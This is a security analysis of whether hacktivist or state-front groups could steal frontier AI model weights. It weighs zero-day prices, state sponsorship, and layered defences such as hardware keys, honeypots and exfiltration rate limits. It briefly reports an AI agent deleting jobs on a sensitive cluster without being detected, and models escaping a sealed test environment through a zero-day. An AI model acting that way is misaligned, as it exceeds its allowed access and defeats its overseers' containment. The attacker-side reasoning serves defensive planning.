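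This is fairly good evidence that hacktivists seldom use zero-days, but it can't rule out that some do. Charrier and colleagues could count only detected and disclosed cases, and they did not attribute all of those. The nine financially motivated cases show that attackers outside government can get zero-days, which supports RAND's high score for OC3.

The nearest candidate for a hacktivist group with zero-days is Head Mare, also known as PhantomCore, which has twice used flaws in TrueConf, a videoconferencing program. TrueConf fixed three flaws on August 27, 2025, and the first attacks using them came in mid-September, according to The Hacker News (2026). No exploit was publicly available, so the group had to develop its own. Positive Technologies, which investigated the attacks, says the group searches for flaws in Russian software. The attacks don't count as zero-day attacks, because customers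 who had installed the August update were safe.

The second case is harder to classify. In July 2026 Kaspersky detected Head Mare using two more TrueConf flaws, which had been in every version of the server since 2022. TrueConf had released updates on June 18 that removed them. But MITRE's *CVE-2026-72529*, the public catalogue entry for one of the flaws, dates Kaspersky's discovery and its report to TrueConf to August 3, more than six weeks after the updates.

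Head Mare may have found the flaws on its own or by studying what the June update changed. If it used them before June 18, they were zero-days. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Head Mare APT Group exploits vulnerabilities in unpatched TrueConf server* (2026) gives no date for any earlier attack, so zero-day use remains unconfirmed.

Kaspersky also now classifies Head Mare as an advanced persistent threat instead of a hacktivist group, because its methods are sophisticated and it did not destroy anything in the networks it entered. SecurityWeek's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Exploited TrueConf Vulnerabilities* still used the old label in August. If analysts stop calling groups hacktivists once they become capable, a search for hacktivist zero-days will tend to find none, no matter how many groups improve.

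RAND's scale doesn't depend on the label. The evidence in the previous section placed Head Mare between OC2 and the lower part of OC3, and its TrueConf attacks make OC3 more likely. A group that can turn three newly patched flaws into a working attack in under three weeks has at least one good exploit developer. But Kaspersky also found commands that failed because of typing errors, so the group's work is uneven. Researchers have probably also scrutinized TrueConf less than widely used Western products, which would make its flaws easier to find.

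### What an exploit costs

RAND's illustrative price for a flaw in Chrome is $500,000, which is fifty times the budget of an OC2 operation and half the budget of an OC3 operation. RAND's price range for individual zero-days is $10,000 to $2.5 million, so even the cheapest would use up an OC2 operation's budget.

More recent figures are difficult to compare because they measure different things. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes a flaw, an exploit that uses it, a chain of exploits, and the access that a chain provides, which are priced separately. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) separates confirmed sales from brokers' offers and from asking prices on criminal forums. Its confirmed examples include the $900,000 that the security company Azimuth received for getting into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers.

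Brokers' offers have risen well above RAND's range. The Dubai broker Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $5 million for Android exploits, according to ForkLog, and up to $3 million for Chrome exploits, according to 9to5Mac. The Russian broker Operation Zero has offered as much as $20 million for phone exploits, SecurityWeek reports. Brokers offer these sums to the people who find the flaws, and their customers would presumably pay more.

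Sellers on criminal forums ask for much less. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records an April 2026 offer of a complete iPhone exploit for $17,000, or between $900 and $3,000 for buyers willing to share it. Even an OC1 attacker could afford the lowest price. But Crowdfense's top offer is about 400 times the $17,000 price, so a seller with a working exploit would have had little reason to advertise it so cheaply. The offer was more likely a fraud, or the exploit did much less than the seller claimed.

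| Exploit | Price | Kind of figure | Multiple of OC2 budget | Multiple of OC3 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, April 2026 | $17,000 | Forum asking price | 1.7 | 0.017 |
| Fortinet network security software | $30,000 | Forum asking price | 3 | 0.03 |
| Chrome | $500,000 | RAND's illustration | 50 | 0.5 |
| San Bernardino iPhone | $900,000 | Confirmed sale | 90 | 0.9 |
| Chrome | Up to $3 million | Broker's offer | 300 | 3 |
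| iPhone | Up to $7 million | Broker's offer | 700 | 7 |

An attacker who wants model weights may not need the most expensive zero-days. Charrier and colleagues found that 48% of the zero-days exploited in 2025 were in business software and equipment, and about half of those were in security and networking products. The Fortinet listing also falls in the security and networking category. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* gives only an asking price for it, but if the listing was genuine, an OC3 operation could have paid that price with 3% of its budget.

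Hacktivists face obstacles to buying zero-days besides price. Brokers mostly resell to governments and their contractors, and an activist group would struggle to become a customer. A group buying on a forum would risk paying a swindler or an undercover police officer. Finding a flaw themselves avoids both problems and takes mainly unpaid time. AI may reduce that time. *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack in which AI agents used two zero-days. Hacktivists are therefore much more likely to find a zero-day than to buy one, and the price lists are little help in estimating how many could find one.

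### Why one zero-day is seldom enough

A zero-day gets an attacker past one piece of software. The device Fisher exploited was at the edge of Hacking Team's network, and Fisher still had to get from there to the emails and source code. Charrier and colleagues advise companies to separate such devices from their most important systems, so that an intruder who takes over a firewall can't move straight into the rest of the network.

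Compromising even a single device can require several flaws. Late in 2025, Google's researchers obtained an exploit for another SonicWall product that combined three. The first two let the attacker get in and run commands, and the third gave full control of the device. Only the third was a zero-day, and SonicWall had already fixed the other two, so a customer with up-to-date software would have been protected from this attack despite the zero-day. SecurityWeek notes that a single zero-day is also increasingly insufficient against phones, which have similar protections.

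An attacker's odds fall quickly with each independent layer of defence that takes another zero-day to pass. Multiplying the midpoints of RAND's probability bands, as for Aeroflot, gives a rough estimate. If an attack needs one zero-day, an OC2 operation has a 30% chance and an OC3 operation has a 70% chance. These fall to 9% and 49% if it needs two, and to about 3% and 34% if it needs three. The estimates are too low for an attacker who can pass some layers with a stolen password, and too high against a company with better defences than the average one RAND assumed.

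RAND observes that monitoring software and a modest number of defensive layers can stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but may fail against one who has fifty. An attacker with fifty can see what software protects the next system and choose a suitable exploit.

A hacktivist group without a stock of zero-days would have to start looking for a flaw at that point. If each search took as long as Fisher's, the group would have to stay hidden inside the network for another two weeks at every layer. It would also need a copy of the software to study, which may be hard to get if the company developed it in-house. A team of ten could search for several flaws at once, but only after learning which products the company used.

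## Groups that act for a state

A government can supply much of what hacktivists lack, including paid staff, protection from arrest and a stock of zero-days. US officials say that some of the most damaging attacks claimed by hacktivist groups were carried out by governments using a false name. Planners who count those attacks as hacktivism will overrate independent groups. They can also overrate state-controlled groups by assuming that a state puts its full strength behind each one.

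### How far a government can be involved

A government may tolerate hackers as long as they attack foreigners. It may encourage them, as Ukraine's did when it called for volunteers to form the IT Army. It may give them money or tools, or choose their targets. In the most extreme case, government officers do the hacking themselves and invent an activist group to take the credit.

These kinds of involvement help an operation in different ways. Tolerance gives hackers time, because they needn't fear a police raid, but it doesn't make them more skilled. Encouragement brings recruits. Money and tools can lift an operation into a higher category on RAND's scale. Direction alone adds little, since amateurs don't become more capable when an officer tells them to attack a water plant. Officers who run the whole operation can, in principle, use anything their agency has.

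Some of the pro-Ukrainian groups described earlier also belong on this range. The Cyber Partisans have passed stolen data to Ukrainian intelligence, and BO Team has worked with Ukraine's military intelligence. This cooperation doesn't prove that the agencies gave the groups anything in return. But if they did, the groups' record slightly overstates what hacktivists can do on their own.

### Handala and Iran's intelligence ministry

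Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian hacktivist group. On March 19, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites and said that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security had used all of them. Two were in Handala's name, and the other two belonged to an invented hacktivist group that had claimed thefts from the Albanian government in 2022. The FBI linked the four sites through shared leak pages, Iranian internet addresses and a common "playbook" of destructive attacks and "faketivist" leaks.

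This evidence is strong but falls short of proof. A judge can approve a seizure on much less evidence than a conviction requires, and Iranian addresses don't show who gave the orders. The United States was also at war with Iran when it made the announcement, although the investigation went back to 2022, well before the war, according to The National (2026). SecurityWeek notes that security researchers already widely regarded Handala as a cover for Void Manticore, a hacking group that they believe the ministry directs. *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (Israel National News, 2026) is weaker evidence because it relies on a Telegram channel affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the commander's name.

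Handala's best-known attack hit the US medical equipment maker Stryker on March 11, 2026. It wiped thousands of the company's systems and disrupted its work for two to three weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) and SecurityWeek. Later that month the group published personal emails and photographs of the FBI's director. *From FBI chief to US jails* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that the FBI said the material was old and contained no government information.

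In December, Reuters reported that bomb threats had appeared on inmates' tablets at jails in Texas, Iowa and Oklahoma. The stolen files included inmates' calls, body-camera footage and data on warrants, according to Arab News' *Iran-linked hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats to jails* (2026). The hackers gave Reuters about 130 gigabytes, a small fraction of the terabytes that a frontier model's weights take up. They may have taken much more from the jails, but the sample doesn't show that they can move terabytes.

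One of Handala's other operations needed no hacking. In October its Telegram channel showed bouquets and letters outside Israeli polling sites (Combs, 2026, *Iran-linked Handala hacking group sends bouquets and letters to Israel polling sites*). A florist could have delivered the flowers, so the stunt is poor evidence that the group has agents in Israel.

### CyberAv3ngers and the Revolutionary Guards

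CyberAv3ngers became widely known in November 2023, when it broke into Israeli-made controllers at water companies and other sites in several countries. The FBI and its partners called the name a "persona" used by hackers affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Responsible for Malicious Cyber Activities on Critical Infrastructure* announced sanctions in February 2024 on six officials of the Guards' cyber command, and CyberScoop's *U.S. government sanctions Iranian officials over Pennsylvania water facility hack* connects the sanctions to CyberAv3ngers. The attribution is fairly convincing because US agencies have kept to it since 2023, but their advisories and sanctions notices give outsiders little of the evidence to check.

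The 2023 break-ins took little skill. The Defense Department's *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) reports that the controllers were reachable from the internet and had default passwords. It also says the group had falsely claimed earlier break-ins in Israel. The hackers compromised at least 75 devices and left anti-Israel messages on them. They also replaced the devices' control instructions with their own, which amateurs with a list of passwords probably could not have done.

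The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a more ambitious campaign that year, in which intruders copied and changed the files that control industrial equipment. Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns without alerting the operators. The US agencies attribute the campaign to "Iranian-affiliated" hackers and compare it to the work of CyberAv3ngers, but do not say that the same group was responsible.

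The security company Palo Alto Networks does name CyberAv3ngers. Its researchers found that the group had spent 18 months preparing and had rented more than 65 servers, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). One server in Switzerland appears both in their findings and on the FBI's list. This suggests that the company and the FBI were tracking the same hackers, but it is not independent confirmation, because the researchers may have started from the FBI's list. Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) describes a shift since 2023 from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging those that handle safety.

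The preparation alone puts this campaign above OC2. A single person working one day a week for 18 months would put in 3.6 person-months, while the OC2 limit is about one. If all 65 servers ran the whole time and each cost $50 a month, which is a guess, the total would be $58,500, nearly six times the OC2 budget and about 6% of the OC3 budget. Yet the hackers got in through equipment that its owners had left exposed to the internet, and they needed no zero-day. The campaign is good evidence of the group's patience and engineering skill, but it does little to show that the group could get into a well-defended company.

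### Cyber Army of Russia Reborn and the GRU

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced an indictment alleging that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had founded, funded and directed Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR). Someone using the name "Cyber_1ce_Killer", which prosecutors associate with at least one GRU officer, allegedly told the group's leaders what kinds of victims to attack. His organisation allegedly also paid for the group's access to criminal services, including DDoS-for-hire subscriptions.

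The indictment is more specific than an advisory because it describes payments and instructions that prosecutors would have to defend in court. Its claims are still allegations, and the defendant, a Ukrainian woman named Victoria Dubranova, pleaded not guilty. The charges concern damage to computers and water systems, conspiracy, and fraud. None appears to depend on who founded the group, so even a conviction might not settle the GRU's role.

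CARR at times had more than 100 members, some of them juveniles. Prosecutors say that some of its attacks spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water, and that another spoiled thousands of pounds of meat at a Los Angeles plant and set off an ammonia leak. Despite this damage, the US agencies rated the group's skills as limited in their December 2025 advisory. Its known operations belong in OC1 or the lower part of OC2, even though its alleged sponsor can do far more.

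Prosecutors call CARR "state-sponsored" and NoName057(16) "state-sanctioned". But they also allege that staff of a centre created by presidential order helped write NoName057(16)'s attack program, so the difference between the labels is smaller than it sounds. NoName057(16) paid its most active volunteers in cryptocurrency, so some of them had a financial motive as well as a political one.

### Predatory Sparrow

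Predatory Sparrow, which appeared in 2021, attacks Iran. It has claimed attacks that disrupted petrol stations across the country in 2021 and 2023. In 2022, it claimed an attack on steelworks and published video of a fire on a factory floor. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, it said it had destroyed data at the Iranian bank Sepah. It also took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from the exchange Nobitex and sent it to addresses that nobody can access.

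Iran and many outside analysts suspect Israel, which has not confirmed any link. Their suspicion rests on the group's choice of targets, its timing and its skill with industrial equipment. No public US indictment, sanctions notice or court-approved seizure supports it, whereas each of the other three cases has at least one. The Nobitex theft makes an ordinary criminal motive unlikely, because a criminal would have kept the money, but a committed independent group could also have given it up.

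Uncertainty about state links matters more for Predatory Sparrow than for the other groups because it seems so capable. If it were independent, it might be the strongest hacktivist group on record, and planners would have to raise their estimate of what hacktivists can do. A state link seems more likely, so planners can reasonably leave the group out of that estimate and note separately how much including it would change the result.

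### Score the operation, whatever its name

RAND's scale rates operations by their resources, so the score for a state front's operation should reflect the people, time, money, infrastructure and access behind it, regardless of which group claims responsibility. That includes whatever the sponsor contributed to the operation, but not resources it could have contributed and didn't.

The group that publishes stolen data may not be the group that stole it. DomainTools' *MrHex* (2026) describes a set of online personas that publish stolen data and call Handala their "brothers". One of them claimed that Handala had supplied information on Israeli and US targets for the group to redistribute, and some of the same material later appeared on its sites. If the claim is true, an analyst who rated MrHex on those leaks would be rating Handala's work.

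The table applies the rule to the four groups. The categories are rough because outsiders don't know how many people worked on most of these operations.

| Operation | Government link | Resources visible to outsiders | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handala's bouquets, 2026 | Strong evidence that Iran's intelligence ministry runs the group | Flowers and letters | Not a cyber operation |
| Handala's attack on Stryker, 2026 | As above | Enough access to wipe thousands of systems; people and time unknown | OC2 or OC3 |
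| CyberAv3ngers' 2023 campaign | Consistent US attribution to the Revolutionary Guards | Default passwords, custom control instructions | OC1 or OC2 |
| The 2026 campaign against industrial controllers | Official attribution to Iran; Palo Alto Networks names CyberAv3ngers | 18 months of preparation, more than 65 servers | OC3 |
| CARR's floods and break-ins | Detailed allegations against the GRU | Rented attack services, one or a few capable hackers | OC1 or low OC2 |
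| Predatory Sparrow's attack on steelworks, 2022 | Suspected link to Israel, unconfirmed | Apparent knowledge of industrial equipment; the rest unknown | OC3 or OC4 |

A state sponsor has good reasons not to share its best tools. An intelligence agency that gave them to a group with teenage members would soon lose control of them, and investigators who found the tools could trace them to the agency. Simple attacks may also be all the sponsor wants. Alex Orleans of the security company Sublime Security told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Iran's attacks are meant mainly to have a psychological effect on the American public and on the hackers' own superiors. Breaking into an exposed water controller serves that purpose as well as using a zero-day would.

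But the government behind a front can decide to lend it more resources, so the front's past operations are a poor guide to its upper limit. Past operations are a better guide to what an independent group might do next, because it has no such backing.

### When the defender can't tell

All of this assumes that someone has had time to investigate. In late July 2026, hackers attacked more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota within two days. US intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely responsible but had not reached a firm conclusion. Officials warned that the attackers might be posing as Iranians, although former intelligence officials thought that unlikely (Society of Environmental Journalists, *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems*, 2026). The security company Tenable noted that the pattern matched CyberAv3ngers but would not name a culprit (Washington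 Examiner, *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems*, 2026). President Trump rejected the attribution and blamed Minnesota (Schneier, *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems*, 2026).

A matching pattern is weak evidence in such cases. Microsoft observed that pro-Russian hacktivists attacked exposed US water equipment only months after CyberAv3ngers did. Each victim also sees only a small part of the campaign. In the city of Braham, one plant went offline. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) describes attacks "months in the making", and The Record later counted at least 12 affected states.

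Braham didn't need to know who the attackers were to recover. Its staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. An AI company could likewise start by cutting off the intruder's access and checking whether anything had left the network. The attacker's identity matters more afterwards, when the company has to decide how hard to look for a second way in and whether to expect a better-equipped attempt. It also affects whether the company's defences failed to do what it had promised, since Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded some attackers with state backing.

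During an attack, the intruder's behaviour is a better guide to its capability than the name it uses. Custom tools, several zero-days or a quick return after being removed would justify preparing for OC3 or above, whoever claimed responsibility. Treating every defaced web page as a possible state operation would exhaust the security staff. A quiet theft is harder to judge, because a government that wanted a model's weights for itself would have little reason to announce the break-in under any name. A hacktivist claim might appear only later, if the government wanted to embarrass the company or hide its own part in the theft.

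## What well-secured weight storage demands of an attacker

A hacktivist group and a state front that break into the same AI company face the same defences around the weights. Those defences can be much stronger than those hacktivists have beaten so far. Aeroflot, for instance, had servers without multifactor authentication and did little to restrict a contractor that intruders had already used once.

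RAND's SL3 benchmark is designed for a more capable attacker. Nevo and colleagues write that a company at this level must expect intruders to have access or abilities it did not foresee, because the intruders work at the company, have zero-days or have studied the system for longer than its developers have. Each defence therefore has to provide some protection even after another fails.

### Getting a foothold

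An outsider often starts with an employee's laptop or phone. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections describes devices that run only programs on an approved list and are monitored by software for suspicious behaviour. The company claims only that this stops "less sophisticated malware". Even so, a home-made backdoor such as the Cyber Partisans' Vasilek would not be on the list, so the group would have to bypass the list to run it.

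An attacker can get around a restriction to approved programs by exploiting a flaw in one of them. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to restrict devices that fell behind on important updates, which would leave intruders few known flaws to exploit. They would then need a zero-day, and an OC2 operation lacks the time and money to count on having one.

The next obstacle is the login. Employees prove who they are with a hardware key, a small device that they plug in or tap. The key responds only to the genuine login page, so an attacker who gets an employee to type a password into a fake page still cannot log in. The SL2 benchmark already includes such keys for sensitive work. They make social engineering, one of the two methods at which an OC2 attacker does best, much less useful. The attacker's high score for social engineering assumes a company at SL1, where a weaker second proof of identity,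 such as a code sent by text message, might be enough to log in.

An intruder who controls a laptop may still be able to act through it once its owner has logged in. According to the blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic makes this harder by requiring privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour and by rejecting privileged operations from unapproved locations. An OC2 operation lacks the people to exploit such short openings, because one person can't watch several compromised laptops around the clock for the hour when the right employee is working.

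### Getting from a login to the weights

A compromised laptop and a valid login are of little use if their owner has no access to the weights. If 30 of a company's 3,000 employees have access, an attacker who deceives an employee at random has a 1% chance of getting one of them, so he first has to find out who they are. An OC2 operation has only several weeks for the whole theft, which leaves little time for this.

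RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights, but gives no figures.

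Under two-person approval, an attacker who has captured one employee's account must also deceive a colleague or control both accounts at once. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's consent, and the permission soon expires. If an attacker had an independent one-in-five chance of deceiving each person, he would have a one-in-25 chance of deceiving both. An OC2 operation lacks the staff to run two deceptions together and the inside knowledge to invent a reason that a specialist would accept.

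But this rule covers only people. The programs that answer customers' requests have to load the weights without anyone's approval, so an intruder may prefer to attack those programs. Restricted interfaces are the main protection, because researchers and programs need to use the weights but seldom need to copy the file. At SL3, authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying harder. The code that touches the weights does as little as possible and contains as little outside code as possible.

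The aim is to shrink the attack surface, meaning the places where an intruder might find a flaw. Nevo and colleagues quote the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Finding a flaw in a small, well-reviewed program takes specialised skill and usually a copy of the program to study. The OC2 attacker is one broadly capable person who probably has neither.

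SL4 moves some of this protection into hardware. It includes confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even while the processor uses them, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine still can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

### Staying unnoticed

The company's security staff are also looking for the intruder. The SL3 benchmark includes people who review sensitive activity, software that searches for anything unusual, and honeypots. Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights as bait. The TwoNet attacker spent more than a day in a fake water plant, apparently without noticing that it was fake. An attacker who made the same mistake with fake weights would alert the security staff by opening the file.

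Avoiding such traps requires knowing what normal work looks like inside the company. Outsiders can learn this only by watching for a long time, and an OC2 operation is too short for that.

Monitoring has gaps, however. According to the blogger's summary of the August Risk Report, Anthropic did not log one employee's use of AI agents, and one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Monitoring had not detected the agents, and the company discovered them because of the damage. A thief who copied files and deleted nothing would not have been discovered that way. An employee had started these agents legitimately, so the case doesn't prove that an outsider would also have gone undetected.

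According to the same summary, someone from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. That is about the amount of work in an OC2 operation, but the tester presumably had the company's cooperation, whereas an outsider would have to gain access first.

### Getting terabytes out

The last defence is a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" in May 2025 and expected eventually to set them so low that an intruder would struggle to copy the weights before being detected, even after taking over much of the company's other systems. By August 2026 Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

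The table shows how such limits affect the theft of one terabyte. The last column is based on the assumption that an intruder faces the same risk of discovery every day and has a 50% chance of remaining undetected for 14 days, the median time to discovery in Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy one terabyte | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Almost 100% |
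| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 96% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 63% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 1% |

The percentages are rough. Mandiant's figure covers victims of all kinds, and a company guarding its weights should notice an intruder sooner. But an intruder who has survived for a month may be better at hiding than average, which would raise the odds for the slowest copy. Even so, the limit clearly turns a task that takes minutes into one that requires months of persistence.

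At one megabit per second, an OC2 operation that copied for four weeks would get about 300 gigabytes, less than a third of the one-terabyte file. An OC3 operation could copy the whole file in its four months. Copying a five-terabyte model would take 15 months, longer than an OC3 operation has. The OC2 operation fails here because it lacks persistence, which a larger budget wouldn't directly provide.

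The Cyber Partisans may have this kind of patience. If they copied Roskomnadzor's two terabytes over 90 days, they averaged about two megabits per second, so a limit of one megabit per second would only have doubled the time. But emails are useful even in small pieces, while a thief can't run a model with only a third of its weights.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them an excellent defence that need not hinder legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The first view is easy to understand because text takes up so little space. At six characters a word, one megabit per second carries about 21,000 words a second, enough for roughly 400 customers receiving 50 words a second each. A popular service has far more customers than that at once, so it would need a higher limit or many machines with a low limit each. An intruder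 who could copy from several of those machines at the same time would get round the limit.

Companies have to move weights between their own data centres, and each exception to the output rate limit that they make for this needs guarding. An intruder who controls the software enforcing a limit can also raise it. In RAND's overview, limits on the output rate first appear at SL4, where hardware enforces them.

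### Two independent layers or four

The SL3 benchmark requires two independent security layers, and the SL4 benchmark requires four. Layers are independent if the flaw that gets an intruder through one doesn't help with the next. Two firewalls of the same make count as one layer because the same flaw would get an intruder through both.

| | SL3 | What SL4 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central storage on dedicated devices, with restricted access | Isolated storage, with output limits in hardware |
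| Using the weights | Software interfaces that make copying harder | Specialised hardware for outside connections, and confidential computing where available |
| Monitoring | Review by staff and software, with honeypots | Enforced time for review, and logs protected by hardware |
| Staff devices | Very frequent updates | Devices with fewer functions, and a ban on unauthorised ones |
| Testing | An elite outside team that can see the design and code | Attempts to extract the weights, and experience with intelligence agencies |
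| Independent layers | Two | Four |

Nevo and colleagues say four layers are needed because states have access to large numbers of zero-days. If each layer takes a new zero-day to breach, extending the earlier estimate to four layers means an OC2 operation would get through less than 1% of the time, an OC3 operation 24% of the time, and an OC4 operation 66% of the time. The high OC4 rate helps explain why SL4 also requires hardware changes rather than extra layers alone.

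Companies can easily end up with fewer layers of security than they need. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" in the environments where it tested models' hacking skills. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, or zero-day. These environments contain models during tests and don't guard stored weights, so the failures are little evidence of how well either company protects its weights. But they do confirm that one zero-day can defeat a single barrier, even a well-sealed one.

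### A chain of three steps

Suppose an attacker enters through one zero-day, widens his privileges and then finds a copy of the weights that is less protected than the main one. The method used for Aeroflot, with mid-band scores and independent steps, gives these odds:

| Step | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual zero-day | 30% | 70% |
| Wider privileges | 50% | 90% |
| Less protected copy | 30% | 50% |
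| All three | 4.5% | 31.5% |

On these numbers, an OC3 operation is seven times as likely to reach a copy of the weights. The gap is wider than at any single step because the attacker's advantages at each step multiply.

The estimate is too rough to use as a forecast. The lower and upper ends of the bands give 1.6% to 9.6% for OC2 and 19% to 48% for OC3. The scores also assume a company at SL1. The SL2 benchmark includes monitoring where copies of the weights are, and SL3 restricts their storage further. If these measures cut an OC3 attacker's chance of finding a weaker copy from 50% to 10%, the attacker's chance of completing the chain would fall to about 6%, even if the company improved nothing else.

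RAND also didn't design the scores to be multiplied. Each score covers one attack method separately, but a company that forgets to install updates has probably also lost track of copies of its weights. Completing all the steps is therefore easier at a careless company, and harder at a careful one, than multiplying the scores implies.

The OC3 column also combines the strengths of different attackers. The attacker best at zero-days is presumably a syndicate, while the one best at finding a forgotten copy may be an employee, so 31.5% is probably too high for a group of outside hacktivists. The chain ends when the attacker finds the copy, but he still has to send it out. A 50% chance of doing so would halve both results.

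### What repeated attempts do to the odds

If every attempt were independent, 15 OC2 operations would have about an even chance of at least one success. Two OC3 operations would have a slightly better chance.

Attempts on the same company face the same strengths and weaknesses, though. In an extreme case where the third step depends only on whether a less protected copy exists, there is a 30% chance that the company has one an OC2 attacker could use. Whether it does is settled before the first attempt, and if it doesn't, every attempt will fail.

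| Attempts | OC2, independent | OC2, shared third step | OC3, independent | OC3, shared third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| 5 | 21% | 17% | 85% | 50% |
| 10 | 37% | 24% | 98% | 50% |

The shared step limits the total to 30% for OC2 and 50% for OC3, however many groups try. Real attempts probably fall between the two sets of figures. Weaknesses also appear and disappear over time, so a company that is safe in March may make a careless copy of the weights in June.

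A company that notices a failed attempt can close the route before the next group arrives. If it doesn't notice, the attackers may have learned something useful, as the Aeroflot intruders presumably had when they came back through the same contractor in May.

### The level companies reach in 2026

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues listed several urgent measures that frontier companies had not fully adopted, including centralising copies of the weights and reducing the number of people with access. They thought most of these could be done within about a year. More than two years later, outside assessments suggest that two leading companies are still around SL3.

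The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Zougkalas, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. All three articles draw on the Financial Times report, so their agreement adds little evidence. Reuters could not verify the report.

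Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, supports the lower reading. She told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and should be required to. She has some connection to the scale, since Nevo and colleagues thank her among the experts who helped with their report, along with Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security.

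Anthropic disputes how the Financial Times described the assessments and says that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but lack of access could make a rating too low, if reviewers miss defences that the company keeps secret, or too high, if they miss exceptions to the defences it advertises.

Anthropic has such exceptions. When it introduced the ASL-3 protections, it reported more than 100 new controls but also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do. The August 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls on the weights, six of them with caveats. Anthropic blacked out the caveats in the public version, and the blogger notes that readers can't tell which six controls they apply to. This secrecy is reasonable because the caveats would help an attacker, but it means the public has to trust the company or an independent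 reviewer.

thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but didn't. The company does hold several general security certificates, some of which required audits. These certify that it follows sound practices, which is a lower standard than withstanding an attack by ten professionals for several months.

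The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* makes a different criticism. Anthropic keeps its weights on other companies' computers, and the post argues that the weights can't be safer there than those companies make them. Anthropic's standard promised protection against corporate espionage teams. The post takes this to include teams at the hosting companies, and doubts that Anthropic could stop them.

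The argument is sound but incomplete. A machine's owner has ways into it that a stranger does not, but confidential computing would weaken the argument by hiding the weights from the owner. Much also depends on whom the standard covers. In May 2025, the month its ASL-3 protections took effect, Anthropic widened the standard's exclusion from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders. The definition refers to people with access to systems that process weights, and it is unclear whether that includes a cloud provider's technicians.

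Activists outside the hosting company can't directly use its staff's privileges, but they could break into the company first. According to the blogger, the August report predicts that this exposure will grow as Anthropic rents more computers from providers whose security varies.

Anthropic says it concluded in early April 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. By early summer most teams had met their goals. Anthropic also reported launching "moonshot" research projects to find unconventional defences against the world's best-resourced attackers.

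This is good evidence of effort, but it doesn't establish a security level. The reviews behind the December report may also predate some of the work. OpenAI has published less for outsiders to compare with RAND's list on weight storage, so its rating depends even more on the two anonymous sources.

### How a shortfall changes the gap

A company just below SL3 should still stop most OC2 operations, because stopping them requires only SL2. The shortfall would matter mainly against the few hacktivist teams near the bottom of OC3, such as the Cyber Partisans, since most groups never get as far as the defences described here.

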